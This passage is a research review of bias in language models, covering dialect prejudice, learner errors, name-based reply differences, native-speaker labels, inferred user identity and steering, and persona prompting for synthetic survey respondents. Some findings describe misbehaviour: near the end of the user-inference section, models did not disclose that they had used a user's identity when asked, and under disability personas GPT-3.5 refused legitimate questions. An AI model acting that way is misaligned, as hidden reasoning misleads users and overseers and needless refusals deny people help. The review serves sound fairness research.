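Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what they think of each speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to 12 language models, including GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave the models sentences such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and, separately, the same sentence with "I am" in place of "I be". The models then predicted what the writer was like.

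In an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues compared these lists with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes from 1933 to 2012. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 survey, while what they said openly about African Americans was closest to the 2012 survey.

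The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and were least likely to match them with psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random noise, and a general bias against non-standard text did not adequately explain the results. Training on human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies guide the model, hid the prejudice without removing it. Research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* found that the programs that score replies during this training tend to give African American English lower scores, which is one possible reason the prejudice remained.

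These models are now outdated, but Törnberg's tests of 19 models in 2026 also found strong prejudice against African American English. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) found it in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The model had to choose, from a single sentence, whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and for 8 of the 15 standard English versions.

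Naming a dialect doesn't always reduce a model's bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias in every model they tested, and it was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. This may be because developers trained their models to speak well of African Americans but not of Bavarians. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that bias was also stronger when models rated matching tweets together than when they rated single tweets. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is also asking for a side-by-side comparison.

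### Replies to other varieties of English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English. Two were standard American and British English, and the other eight included Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and African American English. Native speakers of each variety rated the models' replies on five-point scales.

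GPT-3.5's replies to the eight less prestigious varieties of English scored 19 percent higher for stereotyping, 25 percent higher for demeaning content and 15 percent higher for condescension than its replies to standard English. They scored 9 percent lower for understanding the message. Replies to African American English were an exception, scoring no worse for stereotyping than replies to standard English. Different people judged replies to different messages, and the messages varied in type. The Kenyan texts were letters, the British ones were Reddit posts and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Some of the gap could therefore come from the type of message or from how each group of raters used the scale.

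GPT-3.5 mostly replied in standard English. Its replies to messages in standard American English had 78 percent as many of that variety's distinctive features as the messages themselves, compared with only 3 percent for African American English and 2 percent for Jamaican English. When Fleisig and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, so that it would write in the user's own variety, its stereotyping score rose by 9 percent and its comprehension score fell by 6 percent.

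GPT-4's imitations scored 10 percent higher on comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but also 18 percent higher on stereotyping. The gap in stereotyping between the standard and other varieties narrowed only because the score rose more for the standard varieties (39 percent) than for the others (14 percent).

### Learners' errors and stereotyped answers

Grammatical errors can also suggest that a user is still learning English. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues tested whether such errors make a model's answers more stereotyped. They added errors to three existing tests of social bias and ran them on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

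- WinoBias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences the right answer fits a gender stereotype, and in the other half it contradicts one. The score is the accuracy on the first half minus the accuracy on the second.
- BBQ asks questions that the text doesn't answer. For example, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype.
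- DiscrimEvalGen asks which of two people should receive a benefit, such as having a photograph published. The score is the share of choices favouring the historically disadvantaged group minus the share favouring the other group.

On each test, a score of zero is neutral and 100 is the maximum. A program inserted errors in articles and similar words, prepositions, verb forms and spelling, in the proportions found in learners' writing. It left the people, the pronouns and the possible answers unchanged. The table shows the WinoBias scores at different error rates.

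| Model | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

At a 30 percent error rate, bias scores were 2.9 to 6.2 points higher than without errors. At error rates of 10 to 20 percent of words, which are typical of real learners, the increase was 1.2 to 4.4 points. The largest Qwen model was the least biased of the five on clean text, but its score almost doubled at the highest error rate.

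The other tests gave less consistent results. On BBQ, all five gender scores were 2.2 to 7.9 points higher at a 30 percent error rate than without errors. The researchers had removed the answer "unknown", so a model that would normally decline to guess had to pick someone. On DiscrimEvalGen, the models already favoured women, and errors strengthened this preference in four of the five. For race and religion, the changes were smaller and sometimes went in the other direction.

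An example from Mistral's answers suggests how errors have this effect. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" refers to the housekeeper, and the model got this right ten times out of ten. When the researchers misspelled "The", inserted "at" before the verb and changed "helped" to "help", it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and one of its explanations was that housekeepers are typically female. With "her" in place of "him" and the same errors, it still chose the housekeeper every time. The sentence was still understandable, but the model relied on the stereotype when errors made the grammar less certain.

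The accuracy figures fit this explanation. At the highest error rate, Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell by 5.8 points on sentences that match the stereotype and 11.3 points on those that contradict it. Preposition errors had the largest effect, probably because prepositions show how the people in a sentence relate to each other. At a 30 percent error rate, preposition errors alone raised the WinoBias score by 8.2 points on average, compared with 5.0 for the four error types combined and 1.9 for errors in articles and similar words.

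Errors mostly had no effect when they were in the instructions to the model rather than in the sentence about the two people. If the models had been responding to signs that the writer was foreign, errors in either place should have had an effect. The errors apparently made the sentence harder for the models to parse, so their answers relied more on a stereotype. The resulting bias is about the people described, but it mainly affects users who write like language learners.

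### Training on text with errors

If poor comprehension causes the problem, a model trained on learners' English should rely less on stereotypes. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,000 fill-in-the-blank exercises with two options each. They excluded every exercise that mentioned gender or an occupation used in WinoBias. They trained one version of the model on clean exercises and another on the same exercises with errors. Both versions had the same correct answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing errors.

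| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | WinoBias, no errors | WinoBias, 30% errors | BBQ, no errors | BBQ, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| Trained on clean exercises | 27.4 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Trained on exercises with errors | 28.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 19.0 |

The model trained on errors scored 3.0 points higher on WinoBias when the text contained errors, compared with increases of 5.2 points for the original model and 6.5 for the model trained on clean exercises. On BBQ, it scored 4.0 points lower with errors. But it was also more stereotyped than the other two models on BBQ's clean text, so training on errors may have helped learners partly by making the model worse for fluent writers.

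The method teaches the model how a group writes without labelling who wrote the text, either in training or in use. A company therefore does not need to record anyone's native language, and a native speaker who types carelessly could benefit too. The earlier experiments with women's blogs and queer tweets relied on the authors having less stereotyped views, whereas here the training text only had to contain the kind of language that the model understood poorly.

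However, the same program generated the errors in both the training exercises and the tests, so the model may have learned that program's error patterns. The program also did not imitate the word order and phrases that real learners carry over from their first language. The researchers tested the remedy on only one model, and its better handling of errors did not extend to a general knowledge test. The next step would be to train and test on texts by real learners, with different writers in each set.

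### Replies to users with different names

A name is an easy sign to test because a researcher can change it without changing the request. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own chatbot, did this with 1.1 million real requests and six models. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of their chats, often because its memory feature had stored it.

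The researchers generated replies to the same request for users with typically female and typically male names. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two replies would be a harmful stereotype, without being told which reply went to whom. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving the woman education projects and the man engineering projects would count as a stereotype, but a chatbot's replies also vary by chance. The measure therefore subtracts the opposite cases:

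$$H=P(\text{stereotype})-P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

If women got education and men engineering in 25 percent of pairs, and the reverse happened in another 25 percent, $H$ would be zero.

On random requests, the rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and stayed below 1 percent for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, made the bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. Before that stage, GPT-4o mini explained "44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants to a user called Melissa, and in terms of chromosomes and genetic algorithms to a user called Anthony. After it, the model told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

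These rates are low, and they come from real requests. They are more reliable for gender than for race. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated with people's ratings at 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. Across tasks, harmful stereotypes were about twice as frequent when the chatbot got the name from its memory feature as when it got the name from a profile the user had written.

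A bigger limitation is that the study kept the request the same, so, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, it could not detect reactions to the way people write. Törnberg's results for names and dialect suggest that a chatbot could pass an audit of names and still give worse replies to many Black users.

### Telling the chatbot whether the user is a native speaker

A user or developer can tell a chatbot who the user is rather than leave it to guess. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Native Design Bias* by giving five models more than 12,000 prompts collected from 124 people around the world. When the models were not told who the user was, native speakers got at most slightly more accurate answers to questions with a correct answer. GPT-4o was 94 percent accurate for native speakers and 93 percent accurate for the others.

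The researchers then told each model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and this description was sometimes false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Writer | Description given to the model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 88 | 94 |
| Non-native | Non-native | 63 | 93 |
| Native | Non-native | 63 | 94 |
| Non-native | Native | 87 | 93 |

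Sonnet's accuracy varied with the description and hardly at all with the writer. It answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although everyone had written in English. Another Claude model, Haiku, tended to discuss the options instead of choosing one, which the researchers often had to count as wrong. The models' knowledge therefore suffered less than the scores suggest, though an answer in Indonesian is still a poor reply to a question in English.

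These models date from 2024, and GPT-4o hardly reacted at all, so the failure is avoidable. In their work on medical predictions, Suriyakumar and colleagues set the condition that no group should do better by giving a false label. The failure clearly breaches this condition, because non-native speakers using Sonnet would have gained 24 points by claiming to be native speakers.

### Correcting a mistaken inference

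A chatbot may also rely on its own inference about a user even when the user has said something different. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using 14,000 artificial conversations and three small open models. In each conversation, a simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or jokes about their character. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian people.

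To find out what the models had inferred, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's activations. After neutral conversations, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 7.4 percent of users as Asian. After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, it classified 98.8 percent that way, although none of these users had mentioned their race. Even when users had stated their gender, topics typical of another gender led the probe for Llama 3.1 8B to misclassify up to 38.6 percent of them.

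A model's replies are better evidence than a probe of whether it treats the user as Asian, because the probe might only detect that the conversation is about Japanese food. When users asked directly about their race or another characteristic, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when one user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor who only asked the chatbot what it had inferred would have missed this.

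The remedy was to steer the model's activations towards the identity the user had stated. The probe has a set of weights $w_c$ for each group $c$, which point in the direction associated with that group. The researchers multiplied the weights by a number $N$ and added the result to the activations $v$ in some of the model's layers:

$$v'=v+N\,w_c$$

This worked well. By the end of the conversation, the model rated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77 percent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. If $N$ is too large, the reply consists only of the group's name. Steering also made the models mention the user's group more often, which is useful if the user asked for books about people like them but could be irritating in advice on fixing a bicycle.

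Steering failed when users had not stated an identity and the chatbot should not have assumed one. Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information", which the probe had learned from introductions such as a plain greeting, but the replies to indirect questions then generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Pushing a model towards a typical anonymous greeting may do little to remove what it has inferred from six questions about miso soup. Karvonen and Marks's method for job applications, which moves the activations to a midpoint between groups, might work better here, but Neplenbroek and colleagues did not try it.

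### Instructing the chatbot to ignore dialect

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but they can still write instructions. Ullasci and colleagues tested three prompting methods on their 15 pairs of sentences, using eight questions about the writer's character, job, background and so on. The first, role prompting, told the model to act as an unbiased linguistic analyst and answer from the content alone. The second asked it to reason step by step about whether its judgement rested on what the person had said or how they had said it. In the third, the model's answer went to a critic, which looked for stereotypes, and then to a reviser.

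Another language model scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for African American English than for standard English.

| Model | No instruction | Role prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

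Role prompting cut the difference for Claude by two thirds but did not help Llama. Llama trusted 11 of the 15 writers of standard English with an important task whether or not it had the role prompt, but the number of African American English writers it trusted fell from seven to four with the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning also helped Claude, partly because it began refusing to assign adjectives or names. This is arguably the right response, since a sentence about being tired after work is no evidence that someone is stupid or lazy.

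Critique and revision gave the smallest difference in all three models, but the experiment was small. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, with 120 answers per dialect, the margin of error for a change in Llama's difference is almost 0.9 points. Llama's apparent worsening of 0.28 points under role prompting could therefore easily be chance, but Claude's improvement of 1.36 points probably is not. The language model that gave the scores may itself be biased. The sentences were also not perfectly matched, since one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't" and "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in the other version. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

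### Whether the user would want the difference

Suppressing every reaction to the user would also remove useful ones. A learner may prefer short sentences, and a woman may want the feminine form when a chatbot translates "I am happy" into French. A practical way to separate adaptation from stereotyping is to ask whether users would want the different reply if they knew why it was different. A developer could send the same request twice, changing only one sign of identity. If the replies differ, the developer could show both to people from that group, explain what caused the difference and ask which they would choose.

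Nobody would want a chatbot to give them less accurate answers because of their grammar, or to use a demeaning tone because they come from Jamaica. Whether other reactions are welcome depends on the person. Eloundou and colleagues found that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. A user who has said that they miss their grandmother's cooking might be pleased, but one who has given only a name has given no reason to think they would want it.

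Comments from Fleisig and colleagues' raters show how much people within a group can differ. One speaker of Nigerian English was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me", while another felt somewhat stereotyped. A speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect, and a Singaporean found one exaggerated imitation "slightly cringeworthy". Choosing a chatbot's style by majority vote within each group would therefore impose an unwanted style on many people. It would be safer for a chatbot to understand every variety, reply in plain standard English, and switch only when a user asks. When a request depends on identity, as with the festival story, the chatbot can ask which culture the user means.

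The test works only for replies to the user. When a chatbot screens job applications, the user is the recruiter, and any applicant would welcome a difference in their own favour. In that case, the decision should stay the same when only the applicant's dialect or name changes.

Users also can't apply the test on their own, because each of them sees only one reply. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a chatbot should tell users when it has inferred their identity, and let them control how it uses the inference. Users can't rely on asking the chatbot instead, because in a 2024 study they cite, models did not report having used a user's identity when asked.

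## Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group

A persona prompt assigns an identity to the model itself, for example by telling it to answer as a young Black woman. This is an easy substitute for modelling real authors, because it doesn't require collecting anyone's writing or training a model. But the prompt contains little more than the name of the group, so the answers depend on what the model learned about that group in training, which may be wrong.

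Researchers use these prompts to imitate annotators, and market researchers use them to imitate customers. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), such prompts are the main way to create synthetic survey respondents. Most experiments therefore compare the model with readers or respondents, not with authors.

### One prompt and what it changes

A typical prompt, from *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), asks how a person "of gender 'Female', race 'White', age '25 - 34'", with a master's degree and liberal politics, would rate the toxicity of a text. It then lists five possible answers, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", and gives the text. To change the persona, the researcher replaces only the characteristics, for example "Female" with "Male".

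*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example of the effect such a change can have. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment that contained swearing and criticism of men who tell women what to do with their bodies. The table compares their ratings with the probabilities a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave each answer, in percent. A rating of 1 means "not offensive at all" and 5 means "very offensive".

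| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four women | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama, no persona | 0 | 7 | 40 | 52 | 1 |
| Llama as a man | 12 | 46 | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama as a woman | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To measure the match, let $P_k$ be the share of the model's probability on ratings up to $k$, and $Q_k$ the share of people who gave such a rating. The score is

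$$s=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. For the female persona, the four differences are 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 0.67. Without a persona, the match with the women was 0.64, so the persona hardly improved it. The male persona raised the match with the men from 0.76 to 0.91. The women disagreed widely with one another, but the model put nearly all its probability on one answer when it rated the comment as a woman.

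### Effects on judgements of a text

Beck and colleagues tested how 17 models, all now outdated, judged toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance in 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. They gave each model five personas per text and took the majority answer. In extreme cases, this changed more than 80 percent of a model's predictions.

The changes did not reliably make the predictions more accurate. The two best models became 1 to 4 points more accurate at predicting the answers of individual annotators who matched the persona, but were still wrong more than half the time. Measured against the datasets' accepted labels, accuracy rose by up to 8 points on sentiment and fell by up to 5 on stance.

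Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the groups. Five of the datasets had no usable profiles of their annotators, so the researchers borrowed profiles from another dataset. Accuracy still rose by 6 points on one of the five for OPT-IML, a model from Meta. With personas, the researchers took a majority vote over five answers, which is often more accurate than the single answer the models gave without a persona. Paraphrasing the prompt while keeping the same persona also changed up to 35 percent of predictions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly reports that results for the same persona depend on how the prompt signals it.

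Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 newer models on about 7,200 texts that 971 people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Without a persona, the models' ratings best matched those of white and college-educated annotators. In models tuned to follow instructions, personas widened the racial gap. The ratings moved slightly closer to those of white annotators and men, and further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness, falling by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

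The next table shows why. It compares how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for everyone with how far the persona shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Actual difference | Shift from persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

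The Black persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the female persona introduced a difference where almost none existed. Personas improved the match on politeness, but mainly because the models had rated the emails as too impolite and most personas raised the ratings. Only 5 of the 11 personas shifted the ratings in the direction the group really differed.

Larger models did not respond to personas more accurately. But before instruction tuning, personas brought the models closer to every group on average, so the tuning may cause the uneven effect. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) also found that personas had very small effects overall and made predictions worse for older African American annotators.

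### Worse reasoning under an assigned identity

Annotators from different groups may reasonably disagree about what is offensive, but the correct answer to a chemistry question does not depend on who gives it. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models, also now outdated, with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. One of their three prompts named the persona and added: "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona."

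When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, GPT-3.5 answered no. But its accuracy across the 24 datasets was on average 33 percent lower in relative terms (like a fall from 60 to 40 percent correct) when it answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. On college chemistry, it was 69 percent less accurate when it answered as a religious person than as a "human".

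Many of the errors were refusals, which made up 58 percent of the errors for the disabled persona. In one case, the model declined a law question under that persona, saying that it could not do legal research. Accuracy also differed on questions the model did answer. On the college maths questions it attempted under both identities, it was 39 percent less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

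The results did not follow every stereotype, since the female persona had the highest accuracy. The bias also varied by model, affecting 80 percent of the personas in the main version of GPT-3.5 and 42 percent in GPT-4 Turbo. The instruction to mirror a persona's "abilities" may have encouraged the models to act out limitations, and a milder prompt might do less damage, but the instruction does not justify assuming that religious people know less chemistry.

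Telling GPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect. Adding a relevant profession to the persona, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the bias considerably. But this works only if the developer knows the subject of the questions in advance.

### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether a model given a persona answers like a member of the group or like an outsider's idea of one. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. For each question and identity, they collected 100 answers from members of the group, 100 from outsiders asked to imitate or speak about the group, and 100 from each of four models from 2023. They used six measures of similarity to compare the models' answers with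 both sets of human answers.

One question was about what it is like to belong to the group. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 of 48 for white people. This pattern did not appear in more constrained tasks such as judging toxicity, where the persona made little difference.

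When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". An outsider asked to imagine such a person may think of the disability first, while someone who has lived with it for years may see no connection between it and immigration policy.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely states the author's group. Phrases such as "a blind person" occur in text about blind people, often by sighted writers, so a model prompted with such a label draws on what others write about the group. A person's name is more likely to appear beside their own words. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, although not for Black men with Llama 2. Names made less difference for white men and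 women.

A blog post by a blind woman is evidence of what at least one blind woman thinks, while a model's answer in the persona of a blind woman is evidence only of what the model associates with those words, however many answers it generates. Suppose half of a group supports a policy, but a model answering as a member of the group expresses support 70 percent of the time. A random sample of 100 members would give an estimate near 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Ten thousand persona answers would give a more precise but wrong estimate, near 70 percent with a margin of about 1 point.

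For the same reason, persona text is a poor substitute for members' own writing in further training, since it may repeat outsiders' stereotypes.

### Flattened groups

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models answering as a non-binary person often described having their pronouns ignored. The human participants gave more varied accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

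Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the usual training error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70 percent of people say one thing and 30 percent another, the model minimises its error by giving those answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Later tuning is probably another cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The average was 0.92 before instruction tuning and 0.27 after.

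Raising a model's "temperature" setting makes its answers more random, but GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

### Several personas together

A model answering as one persona may give a one-sided answer, but several personas might correct one another. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in four steps.

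1. The model answers a question three times, as a member of each of two contrasting groups (such as a man and a woman) and as a neutral member of the public.
2. Each persona receives all three answers and revises its own.
3. The personas repeat the revision, for three rounds in total.
4. The model, now without a persona, reviews the final arguments and gives one answer.

The researchers used both the BBQ questions that the text answers and those it doesn't. The bias score is the average of two numbers. The first is the usual BBQ score on the unanswerable questions. The second is the difference in accuracy between answerable questions whose correct answer fits the stereotype and those whose correct answer contradicts it. Zero is neutral, and the scores below are out of 100.

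| Method | Llama 8B, accuracy (%) | Bias | Llama 70B, accuracy (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 75.0 | 7.4 | 89.3 | 3.1 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 75.1 | 7.8 | 83.2 | 1.4 |
| Same instruction, majority of several answers | 78.4 | 7.9 | 89.5 | 1.6 |
| Answer, then reconsider with the instruction | 82.1 | 7.0 | 88.9 | 1.9 |
| Debate without personas | 83.2 | 7.6 | 90.4 | 0.9 |
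| Multi-Persona Thinking | 89.1 | 5.8 | 92.8 | 0.5 |

The method therefore did better than a plain instruction to avoid bias, repeated answers, or a debate without personas. Its advantage was smaller on some other models. On a sample of BBQ questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had about the same bias score when it simply reconsidered its answer from both groups' perspectives (2.6 compared with 2.7), but its accuracy was much lower.

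The smaller Llama model improved only on unanswerable questions, where its bias fell from 7.8 to 2.8 because it guessed less often. On answerable questions, its bias rose from 7.1 to 8.8 compared with the plain question, and its accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.6 percent. The larger model improved on both kinds of question.

The benefit depended on the neutral persona, the one participant that represented no particular group. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 77.8 percent and its bias score rose from 5.6 to 7.5, about the same as with the plain question. Chen and colleagues did not test a debate between three copies of the model, all instructed to avoid bias, which would help show whether the group personas contribute anything. Their method also takes about 13 model calls per question and requires knowing which groups to contrast. They took the groups from the test's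 labels, which ordinary questions don't have.

Reasoning before answering can also reduce bias, even without a persona. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to pair words such as "career" and "family" with names or groups, both with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotyped, reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons by default, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though other differences between the two models may contribute to the gap. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

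These reductions are large, but they come from a different test. Chen and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results cannot show whether using several personas would improve on the reasoning that many current models already do.

Giving a model a single persona with a pleasant personality does not dependably reduce bias either. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, gave three models traits such as high agreeableness or low honesty. The personas often made the models' writing more positive, but mostly left the differences in tone toward different demographic groups unchanged. In GPT-4o-mini, some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups while others widened the gap between religions.

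### Wider ideas and real respondents

Defenders of personas can reply that an imitation can be useful without being accurate. A designer who wants to know what might go wrong with a new app needs ideas, not an estimate of how many people hold each view. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, as prompts without a persona usually gave the narrowest range of answers.

But the personas did not have to be demographic. Random descriptions, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice, gave the widest range in three of the four models. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. These alternatives avoid the caricatures that demographic personas can produce. When asked to answer as a Black woman, GPT-4 sometimes began with "Hey sis", and as a white man with "Hey buddy".

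Letting a model invent the personas can also leave some groups out. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models wrote personas based on answers to personality tests, and none of the personas was Muslim or Jewish.

Comparisons with real respondents give little support for using personas to estimate what people think. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two models with American participants in the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 individual answers. Detailed personas brought no clear overall improvement in how well the models' answers matched the participants', and often made the match significantly worse. Answers to most questions changed little, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

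*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a test of how accurately a model predicted individuals' answers across 164 outcomes. Random guessing was 62.9 percent accurate, and the model reached 73.4 percent with an empty persona. Adding 14 demographic facts raised its accuracy to 74.6 percent, and a full persona raised it to 74.8 percent. Nearly all of the model's success therefore came from predicting how people in general answer.

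Training a model on real people's answers may work better than describing the people in a prompt. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a behavioural experiment in which prompted models reproduced the spread of human choices poorly, while models fine-tuned on relevant examples reproduced it well. Fine-tuning, however, requires data from real participants, which persona prompts are meant to avoid.

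## Collecting, inferring and storing sensitive attributes

Fine-tuning a model on real people's writing, or checking whether it treats writers fairly, usually requires knowing which groups the writers belong to. Researchers seldom ask the writers. Instead, they take the group from a profile, a phrase, a web address or a name, or predict it with a classifier.

### Where author labels come from

Garimella and colleagues used three of these sources in their experiments with BERT. For blogs, they took the writer's gender from profiles on Google's Blogger service. Profiles are the most direct source, but some people fill them in as a joke, and people who leave the gender field empty may write differently from those who complete it.

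Reddit has no such field. Other researchers had collected the Reddit comments by searching for statements such as "i am a male", with "boy", "man" and "guy" as alternatives, and the equivalent words for women. Unless the search excludes them, it also matches sentences like "everyone here thinks i am a guy", which a woman is more likely to write. The sample may also contain more talk about gender roles than Reddit as a whole, because Redditors tend to state their gender when it matters to the discussion, for example when asking for dating advice. This might be partly why comments by both men and women raised BERT's bias score, but nobody has tested this.

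For region, the search looked for "i am from" and "i live in", which can refer to different places. A woman who grew up in Lagos and lives in Toronto could count as African or North American, depending on which place she mentioned.

The web pages had the weakest labels. A page counted as Canadian if its address ended in ".ca", and Garimella and colleagues used the three countries with the most pages in each region. The African pages came partly from Mali (".ml") and Gabon (".ga"). For years, the company Freenom gave away addresses with these endings to anyone. Each country supplied a third of its region's text, so up to two thirds of the "African" text may have little to do with Africa. Garimella and colleagues nevertheless take the low bias score of the model trained on these pages as a hint that African Americans' writing reduces bias against African Americans.

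### Errors in guessing from names

Names are often used to infer demographics because almost every account has one. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT models could guess the demographics of 263 users of the social network X from their names alone.

| Attribute | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 69 |
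| Age band | 35 |
| All three | 23 |

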